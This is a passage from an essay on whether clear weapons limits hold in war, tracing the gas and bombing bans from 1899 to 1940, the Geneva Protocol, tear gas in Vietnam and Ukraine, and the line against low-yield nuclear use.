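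Clear rules have also failed. In 1139 a church council under Pope Innocent II condemned the use of crossbows and bows against Christians. A crossbow is easy to recognise, and the decree was short, yet crossbows were in widespread use by the end of the century. The rule against killing prisoners is simpler still. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, found that states had generally followed the chemical weapons treaties, that limits on targeting civilians had generally failed, and that rules on prisoners had worked only in some cases. These results may differ partly because of who can break each rule. A soldier can shoot a prisoner out of sight of his officers, but gas usually stayed in central stockpiles during the Second World War, so an army was unlikely to use it unless someone senior had decided to.

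A clear rule also depends on an enemy able to retaliate. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, describes Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties often helped the two sides agree on what restraint meant, but one side rarely held back if the other did not. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent had stopped. Almost nobody doubted that gas was forbidden, but Syria's government used it on its own people, who could not retaliate.

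Clarity seems to matter most between enemies at war with no common authority, the situation Schelling wrote about. It may be close to necessary there, since none of the three partial rules on use in Scharre and Lamberth's table clearly succeeded.

Even that conclusion depends on cases that states selected for themselves. Governments tend to accept a simple ban when they can spare the weapon and to ask for exceptions when they cannot. Strong military demand for a weapon may therefore both complicate the rules on it and cause them to fail. Similarly, it is hard to test whether a complete ban on submarines would have held, because the navies that wanted submarines refused to accept one.

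The cases are not independent either. Successful restrictions often build on earlier ones, and three of the seven successful bans on use in the table concern poison, which people had condemned for more than two thousand years before any modern treaty. Those three successes may reflect one old taboo rather than the simplicity of the rules. The table also leaves out the many weapons that no one ever tried to restrict, so it can show which attempts lasted but not how often a clear line would work for an ordinary weapon.

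Land mines come closest to a controlled comparison, because states tried both regulating their use and banning them completely. Scharre and Lamberth rate the 1980 protocol, which regulated the use of mines, as unsuccessful, and the complete ban of 1997 as generally successful with some exceptions. But the United States, Russia and China accepted the protocol and did not join the ban, so the ban's better record comes partly from states that were already more willing to give up mines.

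## Loopholes in the early bans on gas and bombing, 1899 to 1940

Gas and aerial bombing allow a fairer comparison than land mines do, because the great powers tried to restrict gas and bombing at the same conferences and then fought the same wars. The limits on gas collapsed in 1915, but European armies largely observed them from 1939 to 1945. The limits on bombing cities failed in both world wars.

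A ban of this kind can fail in three ways. Its wording may be too narrow, so that an army can do what the drafters feared without breaking the ban. Its terms may be vague, so that both sides claim to be obeying it. Or an army may break a clear rule. Careful drafting can help with the first two problems, but it does little to stop a government that has decided to break the rule.

### The gas declaration, word by word

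In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (ICRC English text), governments meeting at The Hague in 1899 promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". By the end of April 1915 France and Germany had used three kinds of gas weapon, and there was a possible excuse for each weapon in a different part of that phrase.

*"Asphyxiating or deleterious."* France used gas first. In August 1914 its soldiers threw tear-gas grenades, a weapon that French police had already used to catch a gang of bank robbers. By February 1915 the army also had a gas cartridge that a soldier could fire 230 metres. A French War Ministry note, which Germany published in its official *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* of 25 June 1915, described how the cartridge burst and released a liquid whose vapour irritated the eyes, nose and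 throat. The cartridge was plainly a projectile that only spread vapour, so France could defend it only by denying that the vapour was asphyxiating or deleterious. The note did describe the vapours as "not deadly, at least when small quantities are used", but the German statement called this a confession that large quantities would kill. "Deleterious" means harmful, and the treaty did not specify how much harm was enough, so either government could defend its reading.

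The word "sole" in "sole object" had a sensible purpose, because ordinary high explosive also gives off poisonous fumes. The Spectator (1915) distinguished the fumes of lyddite, a British explosive, from gas released to poison people. But the word also exempted any shell with a second function. In October 1914 Germany fired 3,000 shrapnel shells, with a chemical irritant packed around the lead balls, at British troops at Neuve-Chapelle. The 18,000 shells it fired at Russian positions at Bolimów in January 1915 contained explosive as well as tear gas. Neither attack had any effect, and at Bolimów the gas liquefied in the cold.

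When Britain joined the declaration in August 1907, its note of accession described the promise more strictly. It quoted the text as covering projectiles "the object of which" was to spread gas, without the word "sole" (FCDO, 1907). The German shells would have been much harder to defend under that wording. However, the authentic text was French, so the British quotation changed nobody's obligations.

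On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened about 6,000 steel cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas towards the French lines. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* (2020) estimates that they released 150 to 168 tonnes. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the cloud killed or injured 6,000 French troops. Chlorine is asphyxiating and the cylinders had no other purpose, but the 1899 ban covered only projectiles, and the Germans had not fired any.

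The declaration was also weak because it applied only in a war between its parties, and it lapsed for all of them as soon as a state outside the treaty joined either side.

### The argument over Ypres

Britain and France protested that the attack was illegal. Germany replied that the declaration banned only gas from projectiles. On 18 May a member of the House of Commons asked whether any convention forbade gas released in some other way. Hansard (1915) records that Harold Tennant, answering for the War Office, conceded that the declaration mentioned only projectiles but said that its aim had "obviously" been to stop the diffusion of gas by any means. This was a reasonable account of what the drafters had wanted, but it was weaker as a legal argument because they could have banned gas in general and had limited the ban to projectiles.

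The Cologne Gazette, a German newspaper, also argued from the drafters' purpose but reached the opposite conclusion. According to a summary of its semi-official article in the Evening Post's *Defence of Use of Gas* (1915), the Hague governments had wanted to prevent unnecessary killing, so they banned gas shells, which fall without warning on men who cannot escape. The newspaper considered a drifting cloud milder because it only forced soldiers out of their positions, as flooding did, and said nobody had objected when Germany's enemies used water against German troops in Flanders. The comparison does not fit the gas attack at Ypres. Arms Control Law quotes the historian Lutz Haber, whose father Fritz had directed the attack, on how the cloud engulfed the front line within minutes and followed the men who ran.

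The Hague Regulations, the general code for land warfare that governments adopted in 1899 and revised in 1907, also included a much older rule against "poison or poisoned weapons" and prohibited weapons that caused unnecessary suffering. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, a note on a Swedish legal website, treats the gas declaration as an application of those two rules to one weapon. On that view the cylinders were illegal even if the declaration did not cover them, because the ban on poison applied however an army delivered it.

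But the ban on poison was open to interpretation too. Some commentators argued that it covered only treacherous uses, such as poisoning a well, and that an army could lawfully release gas in the open, though most legal experts rejected this. According to Arms Control Law, however, many people saw industrial gas as quite different from the poisoned weapons of earlier centuries.

Germany also defended itself by saying that France had used gas first. This was awkward for the Allies because it was true, though France had used only tear gas, without success. The governments disagreed about whether the ban covered tear gas, so they could not agree on who had broken it first. Scharre and Lamberth note that American newspapers had wrongly reported a French artillery shell that released poison gas, and they think the story may have encouraged Germany to develop its own gas.

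The narrow wording gave Germany an excuse for the gas attack at Ypres, but better wording would probably not have prevented it, because Germany already had military reasons to attack. The war had settled into trenches, and Erich von Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, later wrote that ordinary weapons "often failed completely" against them (quoted in NDU Press 2020). After the failures at Neuve-Chapelle and Bolimów, the army was also looking for a method of delivery that worked (1914-1918-online, *Gas warfare*).

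Britain released chlorine from cylinders at Loos a few months later, and the Allies defended their use of gas as reprisal. Both sides were soon firing gas from artillery, which plainly breached the declaration. By the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million gas shells, according to Scharre and Lamberth.

### Balloons and undefended towns

The first ban on bombing was worded much more broadly. In 1899 the governments at The Hague agreed not to launch "projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*). Aeroplanes did not yet exist, but "other new methods" would plausibly have covered them. The rule was also simple and all-or-nothing, since dropping any bomb from an aircraft on any target would break it.

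The first ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons lasted only five years and expired in September 1905. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons* (1907), flying machines had improved by the second Hague conference in 1907, and the great powers had become more reluctant to give them up. The conference renewed the ban until the close of a third conference, which never met. The ban is therefore still formally in force, but Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. The list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) does not include Germany, France, Italy, Japan or Russia.

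In August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège, missing its target and killing nine civilians. Germany had never accepted the renewed Hague ban on bombing from the air, so the raid did not violate it, although Scharre and Lamberth present such raids as defiance of the Hague prohibitions. The ban had the qualities of a bright line but failed because most major powers declined to adopt it.

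The remaining rule, in the Hague Regulations, banned attacks on "undefended" towns, villages and buildings. In 1907 delegates added the words "by whatever means" so that it would cover attack from the air. The rule made sense for armies on the ground, which have no reason to shell a town they can enter, but an aircrew cannot occupy a city far behind the front. Read literally, the rule would have protected an arms factory in a town without guns, and a city of a million people might have lost its protection because of one anti-aircraft battery.

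During the First World War, Germany carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain. The raids killed about 1,400 people, far fewer than the fighting on the ground, but convinced many British officials that larger raids could break a nation's morale.

The Washington conference of 1921–1922 concluded that governments could not usefully limit the number of military aircraft and left the rules for using them to a later commission, which drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare of 1923. These rules made the legality of bombing depend on the attacker's target, whereas earlier rules had made it depend on whether a town had defences. They allowed aircraft to bomb only *military objectives* and prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians.

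This was a better principle but a more complicated rule. Refineries, railway stations, ports and arms factories are mostly in or near cities, and the bombs of the time often missed by a long way. The drafters therefore required aircrews to hold back if they could hit a target only by bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front line, crews could bomb a town if they could reasonably presume that the military forces there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. A pilot would have had to estimate the importance and the danger from the air, and an enemy would have had to guess what he had estimated. No government formally adopted the rules. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously passed a resolution with similar principles, but it left these difficulties unsolved.

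### From warships to cities, 1939 to 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked each government to promise that it would not bomb civilians or "unfortified cities" as long as its enemies did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily and argued that this was lawful because the city had defences. Poland could do little in reply and made only one air attack on Germany, against a factory.

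Germany was much more careful with Britain, which had bombers. Hitler initially prohibited air attacks even on the British navy unless Britain attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but avoided targets on land because of the risk to civilians.

The limits then weakened in stages. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, and Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain responded by bombing oil, rail and industrial targets in German cities including Hamburg and Cologne. Its crews aimed at military targets, but so inaccurately that in practice they bombed the cities indiscriminately. Germany began small raids on British industry and airfields. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told his crews to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths, and Hitler kept for himself the power to order "terror attacks" in reprisal.

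On the night of 24 August several German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return. Hitler announced that Germany would "eradicate" British cities, and the Blitz followed. Both sides eventually bombed civilians to break their morale, plainly violating their promises to Roosevelt.

Until then each side could say it was still attacking military targets. The people being bombed could not see what a crew had aimed at and had to judge by where the bombs fell. Nobody in Berlin had decided to attack London's civilians, but the British government could not know that. The raid on London was thus a false alarm of the kind that weakens an ambiguous limit in a repeated game.

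Scharre and Lamberth conclude that accident, miscalculation and anger caused this escalation, and that neither government chose it. They may give too little weight to planning. Britain had spent years building a force of long-range bombers, and Hugh Trenchard, the head of its air force between the wars, had argued, apparently without evidence, that bombing did twenty times more damage to morale than to buildings. If Legro is right that armed services abandon rules that obstruct the war they have prepared for, Britain might soon have started bombing cities even without the German crews' navigation error.

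### The origin of the 1925 Protocol

Diplomats had meanwhile rewritten the ban on gas, after nearly settling on a much weaker one. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 referred to a general prohibition on using gas and forbade Germany to make or possess it. At the Washington conference, a subcommittee of experts reported in January 1922 that governments could not prevent research into new gases or restrict their manufacture, because several of the gases had growing peacetime uses. The experts thought the only practicable limit was a ban on using gas against cities and other large groups of civilians, which would have left armies free to use it on each other.

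In their talks at Washington, experts proposed a limit that Schelling later gave as an example of one that enemies would struggle to settle on without talking: "gas only against soldiers."

On the day of the report, the American delegate Elihu Root proposed a resolution that used the language of Versailles instead. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes how the American delegation used public opinion at home to overrule its own experts, who had firmly supported unrestricted gas warfare. Root's resolution became an article of a treaty that never took effect because France did not ratify it. In 1925 governments meeting in Geneva adopted the same prohibition and extended it to bacteriological weapons.

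In wartime, the new wording prohibited "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and all analogous liquids, materials or devices". Each change removed one of the excuses of 1914 and 1915:

- Without "projectiles", it made no difference whether gas came from a shell, a cylinder or an aircraft.
- Without "sole object", an army could not defend a gas shell by adding shrapnel to it.
- With "or other gases", it was much harder to argue that a gas was too mild to count, although governments later disagreed about whether the phrase covered tear gas.

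The Protocol did not restrict preparations for gas warfare. Sir Robert Borden, a Canadian delegate at Washington, had warned that no rule could stop countries from preparing in peacetime to produce gas on a large scale. He was right, and by the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas.

### Why the ban on gas held

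European armies nevertheless kept almost entirely to the ban on the battlefield. A few isolated incidents occurred in Poland, which may have been accidental or unauthorised. Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust, but its army did not use gas against enemy troops.

The wording probably helped, because no government could use a little gas and claim to be within the rules. But legal wording cannot explain all of this restraint. The Protocol bound neither the United States nor Japan. Of the two, only Japan used gas, in small amounts against China, which had none to use in return. The victim's ability to retaliate explains that difference better than the treaty does.

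Fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation either. Britain and Germany could each bomb the other's cities or attack with gas, and each feared both, yet only their restraint on gas lasted. This comparison is the best evidence from the period for Schelling's argument. A government could order its forces to use no gas and expect the enemy to notice if they disobeyed. An order to bomb only the docks depended on navigation, weather and the enemy's willingness to believe that stray bombs were accidents.

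However, gas and bombs also differed in how useful they seemed. Scharre and Lamberth think the decisive difference between the two wars was that by 1939 armies knew gas would not change the outcome of a battle. In 1915 gas was new, and desperate generals hoped it would break the stalemate. Air forces had similarly high hopes for bombing cities in 1940, which no major war had yet tested. Both limits may therefore have collapsed because militaries still expected much from the weapon, and the limit on gas may have held later because they no longer did. We cannot separate this explanation from Schelling's using the history of gas and bombing, because the rule with the clearer line also covered the weapon that armies wanted less.

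Even the clear rule might not have held in a desperate situation. If Germany invaded, Britain planned to use gas on ports the Germans had captured, where the dockworkers would have no masks. It did not plan to use gas on the beaches, where it expected explosive bombs to work better.

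## Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

The Geneva Protocol banned "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" but did not settle whether tear gas, which France and Germany had argued about in 1915, was too mild to count. The question became urgent in the 1960s, when the United States used tear gas and herbicides on a large scale in Vietnam while refraining from using lethal gas.

### "Other" gases or "similar" gases

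The Protocol came into force in February 1928. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, counted 146 parties to it in April 2025. Its English and French texts are equally authoritative. The English text covers "other gases", which on a plain reading includes any gas that an army uses as a weapon. The French text covers gases that are "asphyxiants, toxiques ou similaires" (suffocating, poisonous or similar), so a government can argue that a gas that makes people weep for ten minutes is not similar enough to be covered.

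Each reading has a weakness. Taken literally, "other gases" would include smoke screens, which no government meant to give up. "Similar" leaves unclear what kind of similarity counts. Tear gas, for example, does not usually kill, but like chlorine it acts on people through the air around them.

Britain chose the wider reading. In February 1930 Hugh Dalton, a junior foreign minister, told the House of Commons that the Protocol prohibited tear gas but not smoke screens, because smoke was not poisonous (Hansard 1930). That November the Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, told an MP who had assumed tear gas was legal that he was "under a misapprehension" (Hansard 1930).

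The same month, Britain put the question to the commission that was preparing a League of Nations disarmament conference. According to *The Position of Various Nations During the Interwar Period* (1969), a memorandum in the archive of the biologist Matthew Meselson, France and ten other governments agreed with Britain, among them Japan, Italy, China and the Soviet Union. France's agreement mattered because the narrower reading rested on the French wording. The French delegation added that police use of irritant gas was irrelevant, since the Protocol dealt only with war. The American representative, the only other one to speak, said the matter needed more study.

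When the conference met, a special committee that included an American general unanimously recommended a ban on using any harmful substance against an enemy, specifically including tear gas, but would have let states keep making tear gas for their police. In January 1933 the American delegate, Hugh Wilson, said there was "no question" of using tear gas in war, but that his government would find it hard to give up for police purposes. Delegates accepted a draft article along these lines that May, but the conference failed and the article never became law. The United States could later say that it had agreed only to a draft, and it had not ratified the Protocol.

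### What the United States used in Vietnam

American forces began spraying herbicides from aircraft in 1962 under Operation Ranch Hand, to strip the forest that hid enemy troops and, on a smaller scale, to destroy crops that might feed them. By the time the flights ended in 1971, they had sprayed roughly 20 million US gallons, or more than 70 million litres, over about a tenth of South Vietnam. More than half of this was Agent Orange, which contained traces of dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of its manufacture.

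The tear gas was mostly CS, a powder that burns the eyes, nose and throat. American forces spread it as smoke or dust. In March 1965 reporters disclosed that South Vietnamese troops had been using irritant gases with American help. Secretary of State Dean Rusk answered that the United States was not starting gas warfare. He described the gases as the kind that police forces used, and said that commanders wanted them for riot-like situations, such as when enemy fighters hid among villagers.

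In September 1965 a Marine battalion commander, Leon Utter, used tear gas to clear tunnels near Qui Nhon where women and children were sheltering with fighters. He argued that grenades and rifle fire would have killed the civilians. The publicity alarmed Washington, but the army cleared him, and his superiors then obtained general permission to use tear gas in combat.

Within months, however, troops were using the gas, which rarely kills, to make bombs and shells deadlier. In February 1966 newspapers reported that helicopters had dropped tear-gas grenades on an enemy stronghold shortly before B-52 bombers attacked it. The gas drives people out of bunkers and trenches into the open, where they are more exposed to shell fragments. American forces fired CS from artillery, dropped it in drums from helicopters and blew it into tunnels. They also dusted bunkers with a long-lasting CS powder so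 that nobody could move back in. Estimates put American purchases of CS for the war at roughly 7,000 tonnes by the end of 1969.

CS could also kill directly where there was no fresh air. In January 1966 an Australian soldier wearing a gas mask suffocated in a tunnel that his own side had filled with tear gas and smoke.

### The legal argument

In 1966 Hungary told the United Nations that the American use of tear gas and herbicides violated the Geneva Protocol. NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that President Roosevelt had promised to respect the Protocol's obligations even though the Senate had not approved it. The United States therefore replied that the Protocol did not apply to nontoxic gases and herbicides, rather than claiming to be outside the treaty.

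American officials supported this by arguing that it would be odd to forbid tear gas and herbicides in war, where soldiers may lawfully kill, when governments everywhere used tear gas on their own citizens and farmers sprayed the same herbicides on their fields. France had already answered the argument about tear gas in 1930. The law of war also forbids other weapons that police may use. Many police forces, for example, carry expanding bullets, which the 1899 Hague declaration bans between armies. Tear gas is also more dangerous in war, because a soldier who runs from it may meet machine-gun fire, while a rioter usually gets away.

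The treaty text supported the argument for herbicides better than the one for tear gas. The interwar talks had been about harm to people and animals, and Britain had sprayed crops and jungle in Malaya in the 1950s without much protest. But in 1970 the Pentagon suspended the use of Agent Orange after tests linked one of its ingredients to birth defects in laboratory animals. *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971) shows that officials were still debating whether to keep the suspension, and were planning a study of whether to use herbicides and tear gas at all in wars after Vietnam.

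### From the General Assembly to ratification

By late 1969 the question had become the "stickiest problem" for American diplomats working on chemical weapons at the UN, according to a memo by Lord, a White House aide. On 16 December the General Assembly declared in resolution 2603 A that the Protocol embodied a general rule against using any chemical in international armed conflict for its direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. The mention of plants was aimed at herbicides, and the wording made no exception for mild gases.

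The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the definition by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions, according to *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969). The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against. A companion resolution that left the definition alone passed by 120 votes to none with one abstention, according to a UN table. The resolution on the definition was not binding, and the 36 abstentions made it poor evidence that states agreed on the wider reading. Within two months Britain had moved away from its 1930 position. The Foreign Secretary, Michael Stewart, told Parliament in February 1970 that CS was less toxic than the older tear gases and so lay outside the Protocol. British troops had recently used CS in Northern Ireland.

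Three weeks before the vote, President Nixon had renounced biological weapons altogether and reaffirmed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons. He extended the promise to incapacitating chemical weapons, but *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) notes that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate in August 1970 and asked it to ratify on that understanding. The Foreign Relations Committee refused, and the treaty remained there for four years.

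President Ford's administration broke the deadlock by offering to give up most uses of both substances as a matter of policy, without conceding that the Protocol covered either. The Senate approved the Protocol in December 1974. The following April Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, renounced first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and immediately around American bases, and first use of tear gas, except in "defensive military modes to save lives". Troops could still use tear gas on rioting prisoners, where civilians were screening an attack, to rescue downed aircrews, and to protect convoys behind the front. The White House (1975) text also requires the president's approval in advance. The exception for attacks screened by civilians is close to the justification that Rusk and Utter had given in 1965, but troops could no longer use gas ahead of a bombing raid.

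### The compromise of 1993

The Chemical Weapons Convention settled most of the dispute by making the legality of tear gas depend on its purpose. It defines toxic chemicals as those that can kill, harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals, and it treats them as weapons unless a state intends them for a permitted purpose, such as law enforcement "including domestic riot control". Paragraph 5 of Article I separately forbids states to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare".

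This was nearly the bargain the special committee had proposed in 1932. It removed the argument about how harmful a gas must be to be banned, because CS is now forbidden on the battlefield however mild it is. But the convention does not define "method of warfare" or "law enforcement". When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the president to keep Ford's order in force, so American forces still claim a right to use tear gas in some military operations. In 2002 Russian security forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding an audience hostage, and the gas killed more than 100 of the hostages. Russia regarded this as law enforcement. The convention's members did not decide until 2021 that spraying such drugs does not count as law enforcement.

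The exception also means that possessing tear gas is little evidence of a violation. A government may keep a warehouse of CS grenades for its police. It must declare which riot control agents it holds, but not the quantities. In practice the convention bans only the use of tear gas in war, while it bans mustard gas and nerve agents entirely.

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts herbicides less clearly than tear gas. A chemical that harms only plants is not "toxic" under its definition. The preamble mentions a prohibition on herbicides as a method of warfare, but attributes it to other agreements and principles of law, which states had argued over since 1966.

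### Did the exception weaken the rule?

Critics of the American position argued that "no gas" stands out as a limit because nobody has to ask what kind or how much. Once some gas is allowed, soldiers have to judge how dangerous a chemical is and why the enemy is using it. A soldier who smells something sharp in a trench cannot do that, so he may report a lethal attack, and his side may retaliate as if there had been one.

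Events in Vietnam support part of this. Rusk's comparison with riot control was accurate for less than a year, and after that commanders treated tear gas as an ordinary aid to firepower. Britain's change of position in 1970 suggests that the exception appealed to other countries, although Britain's needs in Northern Ireland explain the change as well as the American example does. Iraq used tear gas against Iranian troops in 1982, mustard gas in 1983 and nerve agent in 1984. Critics would expect that sequence, but Iraq had been building up its capacity to make lethal gas anyway, and the tear gas may have been ready first.

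Defenders of the exception can point out that the United States never escalated to lethal gas in Vietnam, even though it stored lethal chemicals on Okinawa for much of the war, faced an enemy that could not reply in kind, and lost more than 58,000 people. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a study by American officials, did not include Vietnam in its list of lethal uses of gas since 1914, which covered both sides in the First World War, Italy in Abyssinia, Japan in China, and Egypt in Yemen. The officials had an obvious interest in leaving Vietnam out, but later evidence has not contradicted them. In 1998 CNN broadcast a claim that American forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, in Laos in 1970, and withdrew it within a month.

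Fear of retaliation is a weak explanation for this restraint, so a distinct inhibition about lethal gas probably contributed. It helped that CS and nerve agent differ in kind, at least to the army that chooses which to load. Vietnam was also an easy test because the other side had no lethal gas, so it could not have replied with lethal gas if it had mistaken CS for something worse. Using tear gas would have been much riskier between two armies that both held nerve agent. The exception did spread from one use of tear gas to another, but it extended to lethal gas only in wars where there were also other causes.

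### CS in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a harder test of the 1993 wording. In May 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, called both sides' chemical weapons accusations "insufficiently substantiated" (The Kyiv Independent, *OPCW both Russian and Ukrainian chemical weapons claims insufficiently substantiated*). Ukraine then asked the OPCW for technical help.

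The first case was an attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. According to OPCW (2024), soldiers heard a drone and then something hitting the ground in their trench. The man who went to look smelled a pungent odour, began to salivate and left. His eyes watered for about five minutes. Two laboratories independently found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it. The OPCW published that result on 18 November, almost two months after the attack, but an army has to decide much sooner whether an enemy has just switched from an irritant to a lethal gas.

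Two more reports followed. OPCW (2025) found CS in all the grenades that Ukraine had collected from dugouts at two positions. In the third, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), investigators examined the remains of a drone that Ukrainian border guards had shot at as it approached their dugout near Mariivka. Two grenades beside it contained CS or its residues, and there were faint traces on the drone's frame. Ukrainian teams had collected all these samples. The OPCW checked their video recordings, message logs and witness accounts and concluded that the chain of custody was unbroken.

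None of the three reports identified who had used the gas. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that member states had given the organisation's staff a mandate to name perpetrators only in Syria, and would have to decide case by case on any similar arrangement elsewhere. Russia requested a technical visit of its own in July 2025, and was still discussing the terms with the OPCW in March 2026.

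Ukraine therefore made the attribution itself, in a report on the Illinka attack circulated on 17 November 2026. The report was the first to tie the CS to Russian forces, according to Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*. The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows the grenade falling. They also traced the grenades from a Russian state-owned factory through a military arsenal to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. Russia's envoy replied that the Telegram post was a fabrication, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. That objection does not affect the laboratory results, but those results cannot show who flew the drone.

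Ukraine counts more than 14,000 such attacks since 2022 and says that soldiers needed medical care after 3,000 of them. The OPCW has not verified these totals. Ukraine and Western intelligence agencies describe the same method that American forces used in 1966. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*, a Reuters story, describes tear gas driving soldiers out of their trenches so that Russian troops can fire on them.

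The law on tear gas in war is much clearer now than it was during the Vietnam War. The United States admitted using tear gas in Vietnam and argued that it was lawful. Russia denies using it and accuses Ukraine of doing so, and neither government claims that an army may drop CS into a trench. The 1993 compromise settled what the rule covers, but the penalties for breaking it have been too weak to prevent breaches. In November 2025 Russia failed for the third year running to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council (Krychkovska, 2025, *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*). A year later 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. If Ukraine's count is roughly right, these penalties have not stopped Russian commanders from using tear gas.

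A more serious accusation is that Russian forces have used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The US State Department said so in May 2024, and Dutch and German intelligence agencies made the same claim in July 2025. Such use would breach the line that held in Vietnam. The OPCW's laboratories tested the Illinka and Mariivka samples for the chemicals on the convention's control lists, which include chloropicrin, and reported finding only CS and related compounds.

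## Low-yield nuclear weapons and the line against nuclear use

The argument over tear gas was about how mild a gas could be and still fall under "no gas". Very small nuclear warheads raise the same problem for the limit Schelling summed up as "no nuclears", because the smallest release about as much energy as the largest conventional bombs.

### Ten tons of TNT

From 1961 to 1971 the US Army deployed the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that soldiers could fire from a jeep. Its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms and had the force of 10 to 20 tons of TNT, roughly a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb. The GBU-43, the most powerful conventional bomb the United States has dropped in combat, has the force of about 11 tons. Russia claims 44 tons for a conventional bomb it tested in 2007, though no outsider has confirmed the figure. In 1985 American engineers in New Mexico blew up more than 4,000 tons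 of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil to imitate the blast of a nuclear weapon.

There is no gap in size between nuclear and conventional explosions. They do differ physically, since the Davy Crockett would have killed mainly by radiation, with a probably fatal dose reaching about 400 metres. But armies use many weapons with peculiar and horrible effects, and physics does not require them to draw the line at this one. In the extracts that Isegoria reprints, Schelling asked why a nuclear bomb should be so different from an equal weight of high explosive and replied only that everybody knows it is. He thought the belief was enough, whatever its basis. If each side expects a war to become more dangerous after the first nuclear explosion, each will hesitate to cause one.

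Crossing the line is also easy to detect, though less so at the lowest yields. The nuclear destruction of a city would be unmistakable, but a ten-ton nuclear explosion might pass for a huge conventional bomb until soldiers with radiation meters reached the site.

### Eisenhower's attempt to make nuclear weapons ordinary

American officials knew early on that people regarded nuclear weapons as different. NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union. It also predicted that many would still doubt the war was just, and that such doubts would be more common in Western Europe (Schwartz 2024).

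President Eisenhower took office in January 1953, during the Korean War. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviet Union had managed to set atomic weapons apart from all others, and according to the minutes of a March meeting, the two men agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed. In October the administration adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". In 1955, during a crisis over islands off the Chinese coast, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

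Eisenhower never used nuclear weapons. His administration seriously considered using them to end the Korean War, according to *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025). The political scientist Nina Tannenwald believes that fear of the public reaction at home and abroad held him back. In 1958, when his military chiefs planned to hit Chinese airfields with small nuclear weapons if China attacked the islands again, he insisted that any fighting begin with conventional bombs. He also agreed to negotiate a halt to nuclear tests. Schelling took this as a sign that Eisenhower felt nuclear weapons had a special status, despite what he said about using them like artillery.

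Schelling also wrote that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons in later wars, it had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need, so that people would come to see them as ordinary. The war instead set a precedent for not using them. In 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had "loosed the atom against another" for nineteen years, and Schelling remarked that the nineteen years were themselves part of the reason not to use nuclear weapons.

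### Taboo or tradition

Tannenwald calls the result a *taboo*. She argues that people came to see nuclear weapons as wrong in themselves, and that leaders either shared that view or expected their publics to punish them for ignoring it. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, calls it a *tradition*. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) summarises him as arguing that leaders hold back because they worry about their country's reputation, and that each case of restraint makes the next more likely. A leader who follows a tradition still weighs the consequences and could decide that the stakes justify breaking it.

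Some facts are hard to fit with either account. In early 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, began preparing to move nuclear weapons into the country in case his troops lost the base at Khe Sanh. A strict taboo should have kept him from considering it. Johnson ordered him to stop, chiefly because he feared drawing China into the war. Military usefulness mattered too, and a general with better targets might have pressed harder. Scientists advising the Pentagon had concluded in 1966 that cutting the enemy's supply routes would take about 3,000 small nuclear weapons a year, and that using them might lead the Soviet Union to give some to the enemy.

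The two accounts lead to different expectations about small warheads. If the line is a taboo, a small warhead is as forbidden as a large one. If it is a tradition, a leader might persuade himself that a ten-ton explosion in a desert would do little harm to his country's reputation. But he would set the same precedent as with a large bomb, and much of what the tradition protects is the precedent of non-use.

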